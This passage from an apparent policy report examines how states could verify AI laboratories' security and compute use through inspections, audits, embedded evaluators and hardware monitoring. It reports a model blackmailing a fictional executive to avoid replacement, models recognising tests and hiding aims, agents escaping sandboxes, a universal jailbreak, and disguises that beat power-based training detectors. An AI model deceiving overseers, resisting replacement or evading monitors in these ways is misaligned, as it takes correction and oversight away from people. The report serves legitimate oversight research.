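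Model theft also leaves less time to respond than a diversion of uranium. If inspectors detect a diversion within a month, governments may still have time to react before anyone has a bomb. A connection of 1 gigabit per second could copy a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours, and no schedule of visits is fast enough to catch that. Inspectors therefore have to judge the measures that would prevent or slow the theft, and rely on equipment that works between visits.

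Inspection results also go out of date faster for software. A vault may have the same walls for thirty years, so a review every five years can be tolerable if the guards remain competent. At OpenAI in July 2026, a repair lasted one day, so a five-year interval would be far too long there. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that inspection rules would likewise need continuous revision because AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

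Evidence from software is also easier to falsify than evidence from nuclear material. Someone with enough access to a computer can delete or rewrite its logs, whereas Iran couldn't clean every particle of uranium from a renovated building. The closest equivalent to those particles would be the second record that network equipment keeps outside the agents' reach.

AI inspectors must also make judgements that are easier to dispute. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, with a cluster of AI chips, which can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. A chemist can determine whether a sample contains sarin, but two competent specialists might disagree about whether a sandbox is secure enough for a particular agent. B could then dismiss a poor result as an opinion, much as the supervisor at the research reactor did, unless the two states had agreed beforehand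 on tests with a definite outcome.

Other parts of nuclear practice transfer well to AI. The right to request access to another building on the same site within two hours would be useful at an AI campus, because the laboratory may have cleaned up one test environment but not another, and staff would struggle to redesign a network in that time. The IAEA's design checks are also a precedent for reviewing B's building plans before construction.

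The easiest lesson to apply comes from the American visits. A should decide, before the first inspection, when it will return after a poor result and who will pay for that visit. If inspectors find a serious fault in an AI laboratory, A should probably return within days or weeks.

### An IAEA for AI

OpenAI's leaders wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. They imagined an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers secure and deploy their models. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the next month that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but noted that only member states could create it.

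The IAEA has no power to decide how well a state must guard its uranium, or to inspect that security without an invitation. An exact copy for AI would have strong rights to count chips, but could check protections against theft only when invited. To make it able to vet security and containment, its founders would need to give it rights that the IAEA has never had.

They might have good reasons to try. A neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political than a rival's. One group of specialists could serve many countries that couldn't afford their own. The body could also keep what it learned confidential, as the IAEA does with safeguards information, which it doesn't share with its members unless the parties have agreed. B would find it easier to admit these inspectors than A's, but A would often have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence.

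An international body inspecting AI laboratories would find secrecy harder to maintain than the IAEA does. An IAEA inspector who counts fuel rods in a power station learns little of commercial value to a rival. An inspector who has seen the defences of several frontier AI laboratories would be a valuable target for intelligence services, as would the office that stores the inspection reports. A body with staff from dozens of countries would therefore have to limit what each inspector learns.

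Recruiting inspectors could also be hard. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons agency at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Governments could solve this by paying more. Fifty specialists at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, about half of what the United States reportedly spent on nuclear security in Pakistan. Higher pay wouldn't solve the conflict of interest, since many of the inspectors would have come from the companies they inspect and might hope to go back.

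Nuclear inspection rules also took decades to develop. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, and the Additional Protocol came forty years later, after Iraq had exposed the gap in the original rules. Some IAEA members still haven't accepted it. A new agency for AI could save time by borrowing the finished rules, but its members would have to agree to them at the start, without the shock that persuaded governments in the 1990s.

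Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend creating a new organisation rather than giving the job to the IAEA. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, send inspectors when something looked wrong, and routinely visit the most important facilities. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. This is a clever way to handle countries with powerful protectors. But unusual activity mostly reveals undeclared or unexpected training. A laboratory with careless permissions may look normal from outside, so routine visits would matter more than triggered inspections for guarding against theft and escape.

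Only a few countries now have programmes that would justify such visits, and the two most important, the United States and China, are rivals. The treaty record suggests that two states in this position usually inspect each other. Argentina and Brazil, which had each run a secretive nuclear programme while watching the other's, do this through a joint agency. They set it up in 1991 to send Brazilian inspectors to Argentine facilities and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, and then signed an agreement that brought in the IAEA. By then, both had elected civilian governments and they had been improving their relations for several years, so the United States and China would be starting from a worse position.

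## Auditing a developer on site without exposing its secrets

Whoever sends the inspectors, they eventually have to visit B's laboratory, read its files and question its staff. An audit organises this work and ends in a written conclusion for people who weren't there. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders could audit an AI company's safety and security. The procedure is meant for private auditors, but a foreign government could use most of it. The main difficulty would be that B has to worry about everything A's auditors learn.

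### From scope to expiry date

An audit starts with an agreement on its scope. A laboratory has many models, including research prototypes, versions adapted for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than any public product. If B chooses what the auditors examine, it will probably choose the best-behaved model, and even an accurate finding about that model will be misleading about the laboratory. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company. The agreement should also set the criteria for passing before anyone sees a result, and the consequences if B refuses to show something. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion from any refusal without a good reason.

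The auditors then read the laboratory's documents, usually on its premises or on monitored laptops. They need the safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough), the records of decisions to train or release models, past incident reports, and accounts of how the laboratory used its chips. The documents are most useful as a guide to what to check. If a policy requires two people to approve each release, the auditors can pick a release and ask for both names.

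Next the auditors interview those two people and others. They should choose the interviewees themselves, and include the engineers who answer alarms at night as well as the managers who wrote the policy. It helps to ask several people separately who can stop a training run, since different answers would suggest that nobody knows. But employees have to feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. B's employees could face prosecution as well as dismissal for telling a foreigner too much, so B's government would have to confirm in writing which subjects they may discuss.

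The auditors repeat some of the laboratory's own model tests to see whether they get the same results, then run tests the laboratory hasn't seen. They also test versions without safeguards to learn what the model could do if the safeguards failed, so B's containment has to be adequate before they start. The auditors have to keep their questions secret, because a laboratory that sees them can train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues suggest hiding distinctive text among the questions. If a later model can reproduce that text, the laboratory probably trained on the test. Proving that the tested model is the one in use is a separate problem.

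The attack tests and unannounced drills work best after this, when the auditors know the laboratory well enough to target them. The schedule should leave time for a second round, because an audit that ends before the developer's fixes are tested shows only that an earlier version was unsafe. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden requests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but that the institute couldn't properly test the final version.

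The auditors send B a draft of their report so B can correct factual errors, and they record its objections. The final version states what they examined, what they left out and why, what they concluded, how confident they are, and what B should fix. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to its regulator, and a summary to the public. They don't discuss what a foreign government should receive, so A would have to negotiate for something between the full report and the summary.

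The report also needs one or more expiry dates. A finding about how the company makes decisions might hold for six months or a year. A finding about a model may lapse once B retrains it or gives it a new tool, and network settings change so often that only automatic monitoring can keep up. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse or drop to a lower grade automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true. Like the expiry date in the Emirati chip rule, automatic expiry would mean A doesn't have to justify another visit.

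### What a model test can't show

Evaluators have more practice with model tests than with the rest of the audit, and the tests work well for some questions. A model that breaks into a test network clearly has the ability to do so, but one that doesn't may also have it, because the testers may have failed to draw it out. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative about settings other than the one tested.

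The hardest thing to show is that a model has no hidden aim. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of behaviour can't establish this at all, because a model that hides its aim during a test gives the same answers as a model that never had one. They also compared what 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents ask for with what outside testers can check. In all seven of their main cases, testers didn't have enough access to check everything the document asks for. The gap was widest for California's SB 53, because the evidence it relies on requires access that independent testers don't normally have.

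A model can hide an aim this way only if it recognises the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. People scored 0.92. Models can also behave very differently when they recognise a test. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 had the chance to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent where it stated that it was a test.

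Suppose that A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B's model has a hidden aim. A model without one always passes the test, and a model with one passes with probability q. After a pass, the chance of a hidden aim is

0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9)

If q is 0.2 because the model rarely recognises tests, a pass lowers the chance from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If q is 0.9, the chance falls only to about 9 per cent, and if the model always recognises the test, A learns nothing from a pass. Seth and Sankarapu's argument is strongest in the last case. Tests are still worth running on models that are worse at recognising them, but A needs some idea of q, which is hard to estimate for a model that recognises tests well.

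Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a particular ability. A can also check much of what it wants to without knowing a model's aims. Locks and permissions protect the weights from thieves whatever the model's aims, and a sealed network holds a weak agent even if its intentions are bad. Knowing the aims becomes urgent when a model is capable enough to find a way out.

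For such models, Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model. One technique is the linear probe, a simple detector for a pattern in the model's internal activity. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If a check on the whole model had a 95 per cent chance of catching a hidden aim and the same rate of false alarms, a pass would reduce A's 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. But a real hidden aim may not resemble the deception in the experiment, and Seth and Sankarapu say that methods for understanding models' internals aren't yet mature enough to settle the matter. Probing also requires access to the model's inner workings, which B will be especially reluctant to give a foreign auditor.

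### Four levels of confidence

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit deserves. Higher levels require more access and more time. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | What auditors could conclude | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | One system through its ordinary interface, some internal documents | They found no glaring problem in this system | Models nobody mentioned, practice that differs from the documents, any deliberate concealment |
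| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Part of the models' inner workings, decision records, staff from several departments | The company followed its rules in the cases they checked | Problems elsewhere, secret training runs, skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Everything, including weights, with continuous monitoring | The company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring equipment, collusion, altered chips |
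| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The same, plus surprise inspections, hardware tests and several independent teams | The company is keeping an agreement even if it is trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The levels measure how confident the auditors are in their findings, not how good the laboratory is. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a laboratory's security is terrible. A should therefore ask for both the level of the audit and what the auditors found.

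Auditors assume that the company is honest at AAL-2 but not at AAL-3. An AAL-2 audit can catch carelessness, which caused much of what went wrong in 2026. B doesn't want thieves or escaped agents either, so AAL-2 may be enough if B is an ally or a customer whose main fault would be not knowing its own weaknesses. It probably isn't enough if B is a rival. Brundage and colleagues write that even AAL-3 wouldn't satisfy a very sceptical party when the stakes are very high, which describes A's position well if it fears B's programme.

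AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade," is meant for that situation. They mention checking American and Chinese cooperation on basic AI standards as a possible use. The auditors would destructively test samples of hardware for tampering and pay rewards to employees who report hidden computing. One team would try to cheat the verification system.

When the paper appeared in January 2026, neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible. Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at AAL-1. If a state made its tolerance depend on AAL-4 today, no laboratory could meet that condition, including the state's own.

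### Enough to reassure, but not enough to exploit

More access makes an audit more convincing and more dangerous to B. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe this problem for weapons in general in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). States could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm against each other, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that each state must be able to check that the other is complying, and the inspections that would show this can also reveal how to defeat the other's forces. Let r be the least that A needs to see before it is reassured, and s the most that B can show before it becomes too easy to attack. An agreement can work only if

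r ≤ s

If r is greater than s, both states keep arming, even though both would be better off with an agreement.

One case is Iraq, whose government feared after the 1991 Gulf War that UN inspectors would help its enemies, and had some reason to. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. A few weeks later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on the services that protected Saddam Hussein.

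The problem is worse for AI laboratories because the auditors are looking for security weaknesses. An inspector's count of B's missiles is useful to A but doesn't reveal how to steal one, whereas an auditor who reports that a backup server still accepts an old password has told A how to get in. More thorough audits therefore produce notes that are more useful to a thief or saboteur.

A also has a motive to keep some findings to itself. If A's auditors discover ten weaknesses, they could report eight and give the other two to A's intelligence service. B can't easily verify that they reported everything. American teams checking guards at foreign reactors had little reason to withhold findings, since they didn't want the uranium. But a state that relies on the threat of sabotage would like B's laboratory to stay somewhat vulnerable.

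B can, however, fix many software weaknesses in a day, whereas a country can't quickly redesign its missiles or move a silo. Once B has fixed them, information about those weaknesses loses most of its value to an attacker. A laboratory can therefore safely reveal more about its weaknesses after repairing them, which raises s without requiring A to accept less.

### Limiting what the auditors take home

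A and B could hire neutral auditors so that A's own people never enter the laboratory. But few people are qualified, and many of them have ties to a frontier company. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit and require a waiting period between jobs. They also note that accountants' independence rules often treat it as a warning sign when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. An AI auditor could easily exceed that, because there are few frontier laboratories to audit. Even an auditor with no financial ties may soften a report to avoid losing access to the laboratory.

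A team with members from both countries reduces the risk that one side hides findings from the other, provided the members always work together. B's members see each weakness when A's do, so B can repair it. But A's members still remember everything else they saw, and B's members learn how A looks for weaknesses. If the two sides disagree about a result, the governments still have no agreed finding.

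Companies planning a merger face a milder version of this problem, since each needs to examine the other's secrets before the deal is certain. They use a clean room, an isolated place or computer system for studying the material, and a clean team, whose members take no part in decisions where the knowledge would give their employer an advantage. An AI laboratory could ban telephones from the room, keep the auditors' notes and release only an agreed text. The auditors would still remember what they saw, however. Merger teams keep secrets partly because they could be sued or lose their careers, but B could hardly punish an auditor who went home and briefed A's intelligence service.

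B could divide the work so that no auditor sees everything. If one examined the network and another examined staff permissions, neither could describe a complete route to the weights. This protects B from a disloyal auditor, but it makes some of the most serious faults harder to find. For example, an auditor who saw only OpenAI's sandboxes and another who saw only the package service through which agents escaped in July might both have been satisfied.

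Pass-or-fail answers would limit what leaves the building to a single word each. They work better for a narrow question, such as whether the limit on outgoing data is below an agreed rate, than for a whole laboratory. If a whole laboratory fails, A doesn't know whether B has left a door unlocked or missed a filing deadline, but it knows that an attack is worth trying. Ten yes-or-no answers to well-chosen questions can also pick out one server among 1,024, so the agreement would have to limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers.

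An automated inspector could examine everything, answer the agreed question and then be erased, so unlike a person it would keep no memories. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software called PySyft, with special protected chips, to keep each side's secrets hidden from the other. So far they have used it only on small AI systems that aren't in regular use.

The reliability of the inspectors is a bigger obstacle. Outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). B could also plant text in its files to mislead an AI inspector. Better models may solve the problem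 of poor analysis, but A and B would still have to agree on who builds the inspector. Each would suspect a model made by the other of having a hidden loyalty, and nobody can yet test reliably for that.

The last method is to let B repair faults before A hears about them. Governments already do something close to this with American companies. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK institute sent more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded with changes ranging from new rules to retrained models.

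With this method, A may see only the result after repairs. A laboratory that repaired forty serious faults the week before the report could look the same as one that had none, although the first will probably have new faults soon. A could ask for the number of faults, how serious they were and how long each repair took, without a description of the faults themselves. It would also want the auditors to return unannounced to check that the repairs are still in place.

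None of these methods solves the problem alone, but some can be combined. A mixed team could work in a clean room, give B its findings at once, and send A only the conclusions, the number of faults and the repair times. This would require A to accept that it can't check the evidence at home, and B to accept that several of A's experts will know roughly how its laboratory works. That exposure would probably be tolerable for security measures B can change after the visit, but much less so for research methods it can't change.

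### Evaluators with a desk in the building

An auditor who visits for only a week sees a developer's staff at their most careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them permanently, and he committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for others. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, entry badges, company laptops and access similar to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

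Comparing embedded evaluators to bank supervisors makes the proposal sound stronger than it is. A bank supervisor works for a regulator with legal powers and can't be asked to leave by the bank, while embedded evaluators depend on a company's promise. Their planned task is still very close to what A wants from vetting. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes it as checking that the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and examining both the finished products and how the company trains its models.

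Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same for his company. Six technology companies also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" in the White House accord of 29 September, NPR reports, but the accord is voluntary.

Within a week of the essay, Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report. On the day Anthropic announced the choice, more than 100 researchers published a letter on evaluator independence. The researchers wrote that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture and Anthropic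 have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic is also paying for Accenture's work directly, though it says that pooled or government money should pay for it in the long run.

The companies and evaluators then argued over who controls the reports. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions. It says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI says it only removes confidential information and doesn't seek approval over whole reports. Another person told Reuters that a company's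 most valuable secrets can be the same facts a reader needs to judge the risk. Coe and Vaynman's dilemma evidently applies even when the auditors and the company share a country and broadly want the same thing.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Its assessors may see source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, which is much more than most outside testers get. The terms that the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes are narrower than Altman's promise:

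| Evaluator | Task | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | It can publish what staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Looks for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
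| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's agreement lets it report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, and explain how the refusal weakens the conclusions. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect what readers are able to judge. These terms would be worth copying in an agreement between states, because they let readers take refusals and redactions into account. But Mother Jones reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview and can withhold material on grounds of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property.

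Apollo's four months come closest to AAL-2 in length and depth, though on a narrower subject than Brundage and colleagues intended. None of the four agreements approaches AAL-3, at which auditors may examine any system and interview anyone relevant. The blogger also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of embedding evaluators.

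A foreign government could learn something from these arrangements but couldn't rely on them. The evaluators have no duty to answer its questions, and it would see only the public version of their reports. Companies remove details from that version partly to keep them from foreign intelligence services. The four assignments at OpenAI also concern how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice, so the government would learn little from them about who can copy the weights.

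The evaluator's nationality would be another obstacle. Beijing is unlikely to accept an American evaluator's word about an American company, and Washington would be at least as suspicious of a Chinese evaluator in Hangzhou. B might let A nominate one member of an embedded team, but working there permanently would give that person far more chances to learn secrets than a short visit would, so the arrangement would suit allies much better than rivals.

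The UK AI Security Institute's work with OpenAI is perhaps the nearest existing case, since a foreign government's experts examine an American company's unreleased systems. TMCnet reports that the experts received internal policies, access to models' written reasoning, and versions with some safeguards removed, and that the two sides met every week. This access is substantial, but OpenAI wanted the help and the UK is a close ally of the United States. The British experts needed to test GPT-5.5's final safeguards but had no right to insist on it.

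If B already has embedded evaluators, A could still use them as an early warning. B could promise to tell A within 48 hours whenever a laboratory dismisses an evaluator, refuses a request for access or cuts an assignment short. The notice wouldn't need to contain secrets or give a reason. A would learn only that something had changed, but early enough to request its own visit.

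## Checking declared data centres and looking for hidden ones

Before A relies on an audit of B's laboratory, it has to check how B uses the compute it has declared, and whether B has declared all of it. B could mislead auditors about what the chips in a declared building did last month. It could also run its most dangerous agents in another city, which even an excellent audit of the laboratory could miss.

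### Four questions about compute

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts with B declaring which large AI clusters it owns and what it ran on them, using technology that keeps the details secret. A then has to answer four questions, which the paper calls subgoals.

| Question | What could be wrong |
|---|---|
| Did B's chips do the declared work? | B declares a small training run that was really a large one |
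| Do the declared models, data and code have the required properties? | B honestly declares a model that never passed a required test |
| Does the declared work account for all the time on declared chips? | B trains a second model on the same chips |
| Has B declared all its large clusters? | B trains a model in a building A has never heard of |

States that want to cheat will do it where they are least likely to be caught. Suppose A has a 95 per cent chance of catching false declarations, untested models and secret work on declared chips, but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster. B would build the hidden cluster, so A's chance of catching B would be about 20 per cent, however much A spends on better meters at the declared sites.

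The scheme covers work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, and it covers rules about models, data and code. It doesn't cover a company's security in general, but some of its methods would help prevent theft and escape. For example, A might be able to confirm that every copy of the weights is encrypted and that only approved chips can decrypt it. In vetting, though, the four questions are mainly useful for checking whether A's auditors examined the right models on the right machines.

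### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues sort the main methods into six layers. A complete version of any layer would let A answer all four questions without the others, so A could still catch a violation if one layer failed.

| Layer | How it works | Whom or what A must trust | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | B's chips sign records of the code, data and models they ran | The companies that designed and made B's chips | Basic versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
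| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Devices that both sides have inspected | Mostly designs |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and other physical signals, and separate chips rerun part of the declared work | Meters and a separate cluster that both sides have inspected | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Staff who are willing to speak, and B's promise not to punish them | Could start quickly |
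| Interviews | Inspectors question staff on agreed subjects and compare the answers | The inspectors' ability to notice lies | Could start quickly |
| National intelligence | Agencies recruit sources, intercept messages and break into networks | A's own agencies | Already in use, with uncertain results |

Chip security features could provide the most detailed evidence, because the chip handles the code and data directly. They depend on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software can make the chip record each job and sign the record with a secret key. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that chips can already attest that they are genuine Nvidia products with current security updates. But B has physical control of the chips and can attack them for as long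 as it likes. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Software updates can't fix every flaw in a chip, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

With network taps, A no longer has to rely on records that B's chips produce. The two governments would agree on a simple, open design, watch the devices being made, and take a few apart at random. The most powerful taps would read everything that passes between individual chips, but manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware around them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a less ambitious device, a gateway that captures all the traffic entering and leaving a cluster so that the two sides can check it later. The design is still schematic, but it would suit vetting well,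 because stolen weights and escaping agents would have to use the connections that the gateway monitors, and the gateway could provide the second record that agents can't alter.

Analog sensors support what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Suppose B has 10,000 declared chips. In a 30-day month they provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and B declares work that should take 6.5 million. A can rerun random pieces of that work on separate chips to check that the results match. It can also use the sensors to check whether the chips were busy for the other 700,000 hours, the equivalent of about 970 chips running all month. If A can measure the total only to within 5 per cent, B could run 500 chips on undeclared work all month without A being able to prove it.

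The whistleblower and interview layers depend on large projects being hard to keep secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, excluding Microsoft staff, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it is 1 − 0.99^287, or about 94 per cent. With 20 people, it is 18 per cent. B would also pick the 20 most loyal people and watch them closely, so the real figure could be much lower. Such small teams become more plausible as AI systems take over more of the work.

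National intelligence is the only layer that A can use without B's cooperation. Its evidence is also the hardest for A to share, because showing it to other governments may reveal the source. B can always claim that A invented the evidence.

### First tests of the sensors

Researchers began testing the sensor layer on real hardware in 2026. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. He fitted a statistical model to the current during permitted work (answering users' requests or sitting idle) and had it flag anything that looked different. Although the model was fitted without examples of forbidden training, it detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work in a separate test, usually within a few seconds. It raised one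 false alarm in 8.8 hours.

The weak point is the recording of permitted work, because A has to make it on B's chips. Some recording mistakes caused constant false alarms, which A would at least notice. Others made the monitor miss hidden training, and B could cause that deliberately by corrupting the recording. A should therefore supervise the recording closely and later run some known training to check that the alarm goes off, although Kimpson found that this test doesn't expose every corrupted recording.

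Kimpson used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. He also didn't test an operator who keeps adjusting a disguise until it gets past the detector. Two other 2026 studies that he summarises suggest that this omission matters. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector identified training with 97 per cent accuracy on types of model it hadn't seen, and Rahman and Tajdari's reached 98 per cent across nine types of chip. Both detectors learned from labelled examples of forbidden work. On some disguises missing from those examples, Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to 43 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp's fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, although a second test brought it back to at least 98 per cent.

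Unreliable readings can still be useful if A has enough of them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) analyses a whole facility's power use in five-minute windows. An innocent site looked suspicious in about 1 per cent of windows, and even the best-disguised training run looked suspicious several times as often. Suppose the disguised run looks suspicious 3 per cent of the time. A week has 2,016 windows, so an innocent site would produce about 20 suspicious ones and the disguised run about 60. That difference is too large to be chance if the windows are roughly independent. The strategies that made detection harder also made training slower or less efficient.

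These results make power monitoring look promising for finding undeclared training, though not for judging how well B protects a model.

The tests also need to be run in working data centres. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes one way to do this, on a cluster with live workloads. The testbed would combine methods chosen to check a specific claim, such as that the cluster ran only existing models during a certain period. The host institute would then try to defeat those methods, using a plan that Lucid hasn't seen, and the results would be published even if they were bad. This is the company's own account, but A and B would both want to see this kind of test before relying on a product.

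Money is another obstacle. Baker and colleagues say all the technical layers need research funding, and suggest it could come from government AI institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the US defence research agency. Precise measurements might require a sensor or tap for every chip, and manufacturers would then have to make millions of them.

### A data centre that both sides trust

To rerun B's work, A needs B's code, data and weights, which B wants to protect. If B reran the work itself, A would have to trust B's computers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, Harack and colleagues (2025) propose a mutually verified data centre that could rerun the work without revealing B's secrets. They would combine it with narrow-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres. They think this could make rules on AI development in data centres verifiable within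 a few years, if governments make a serious effort.

Baker and colleagues describe how two states, A and B, could secure a cluster of this kind. A supplies the chips and other equipment and guards them, so that it can trust the results. B controls the room around them by blocking radio signals, searching people on their way out, and checking that nothing leaves except the agreed answer. B could then send in a random sample of its training records, and the cluster would rerun the recorded training and output only whether the results match.

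Part of this checking already works on a small scale. Lawfare cites the PySyft trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute as evidence that two parties can inspect code before it runs on secret material. But inspecting a short program is much easier than inspecting a building full of chips from an untrusted factory.

The two states would also have to secure this data centre against everyone else. If it held the weights of several frontier models, even briefly, it would be among the most attractive targets for thieves. It should meet at least the security standard that A demands of B's own laboratory, and delete each sample once both sides have accepted the result. It may be better to build a separate centre for each country than to hold every country's models in one.

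### Using access instead of technology

A doesn't have to wait for all this equipment. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but they argue that physical access can often replace the missing technology. For example, if chips can't reliably report their own location, an inspector can count them in person. MIRI's *Summary* of their work, published in March 2026, says that governments could start such visits almost immediately, with inspectors counting chips, looking for tampering, checking security and installing cameras.

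*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates physical inspection as currently deployable, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Between visits, cameras and seals can show that nobody removed a chip, but not what the chip computed.

Access can also make simple technical limits possible. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast connections within a group of, for example, 128 chips but only slow ones to the outside. A group could still run a model that answers questions, because text takes up little data, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run, in which chips in different groups have to exchange enormous numbers of updates. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any of B's code. The slow connections would also delay anyone trying to copy the weights out.

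If A still can't tell what some chips are doing, it could ask B to turn them off. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require this, and inspectors or other approved methods would confirm that the chips stay off. This is harsh, since the chips may be doing ordinary commercial work, but it gives B a good reason to help develop less disruptive checks. A could let B replace visits with sensors as the sensors are shown to be reliable.

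### How many servers to inspect

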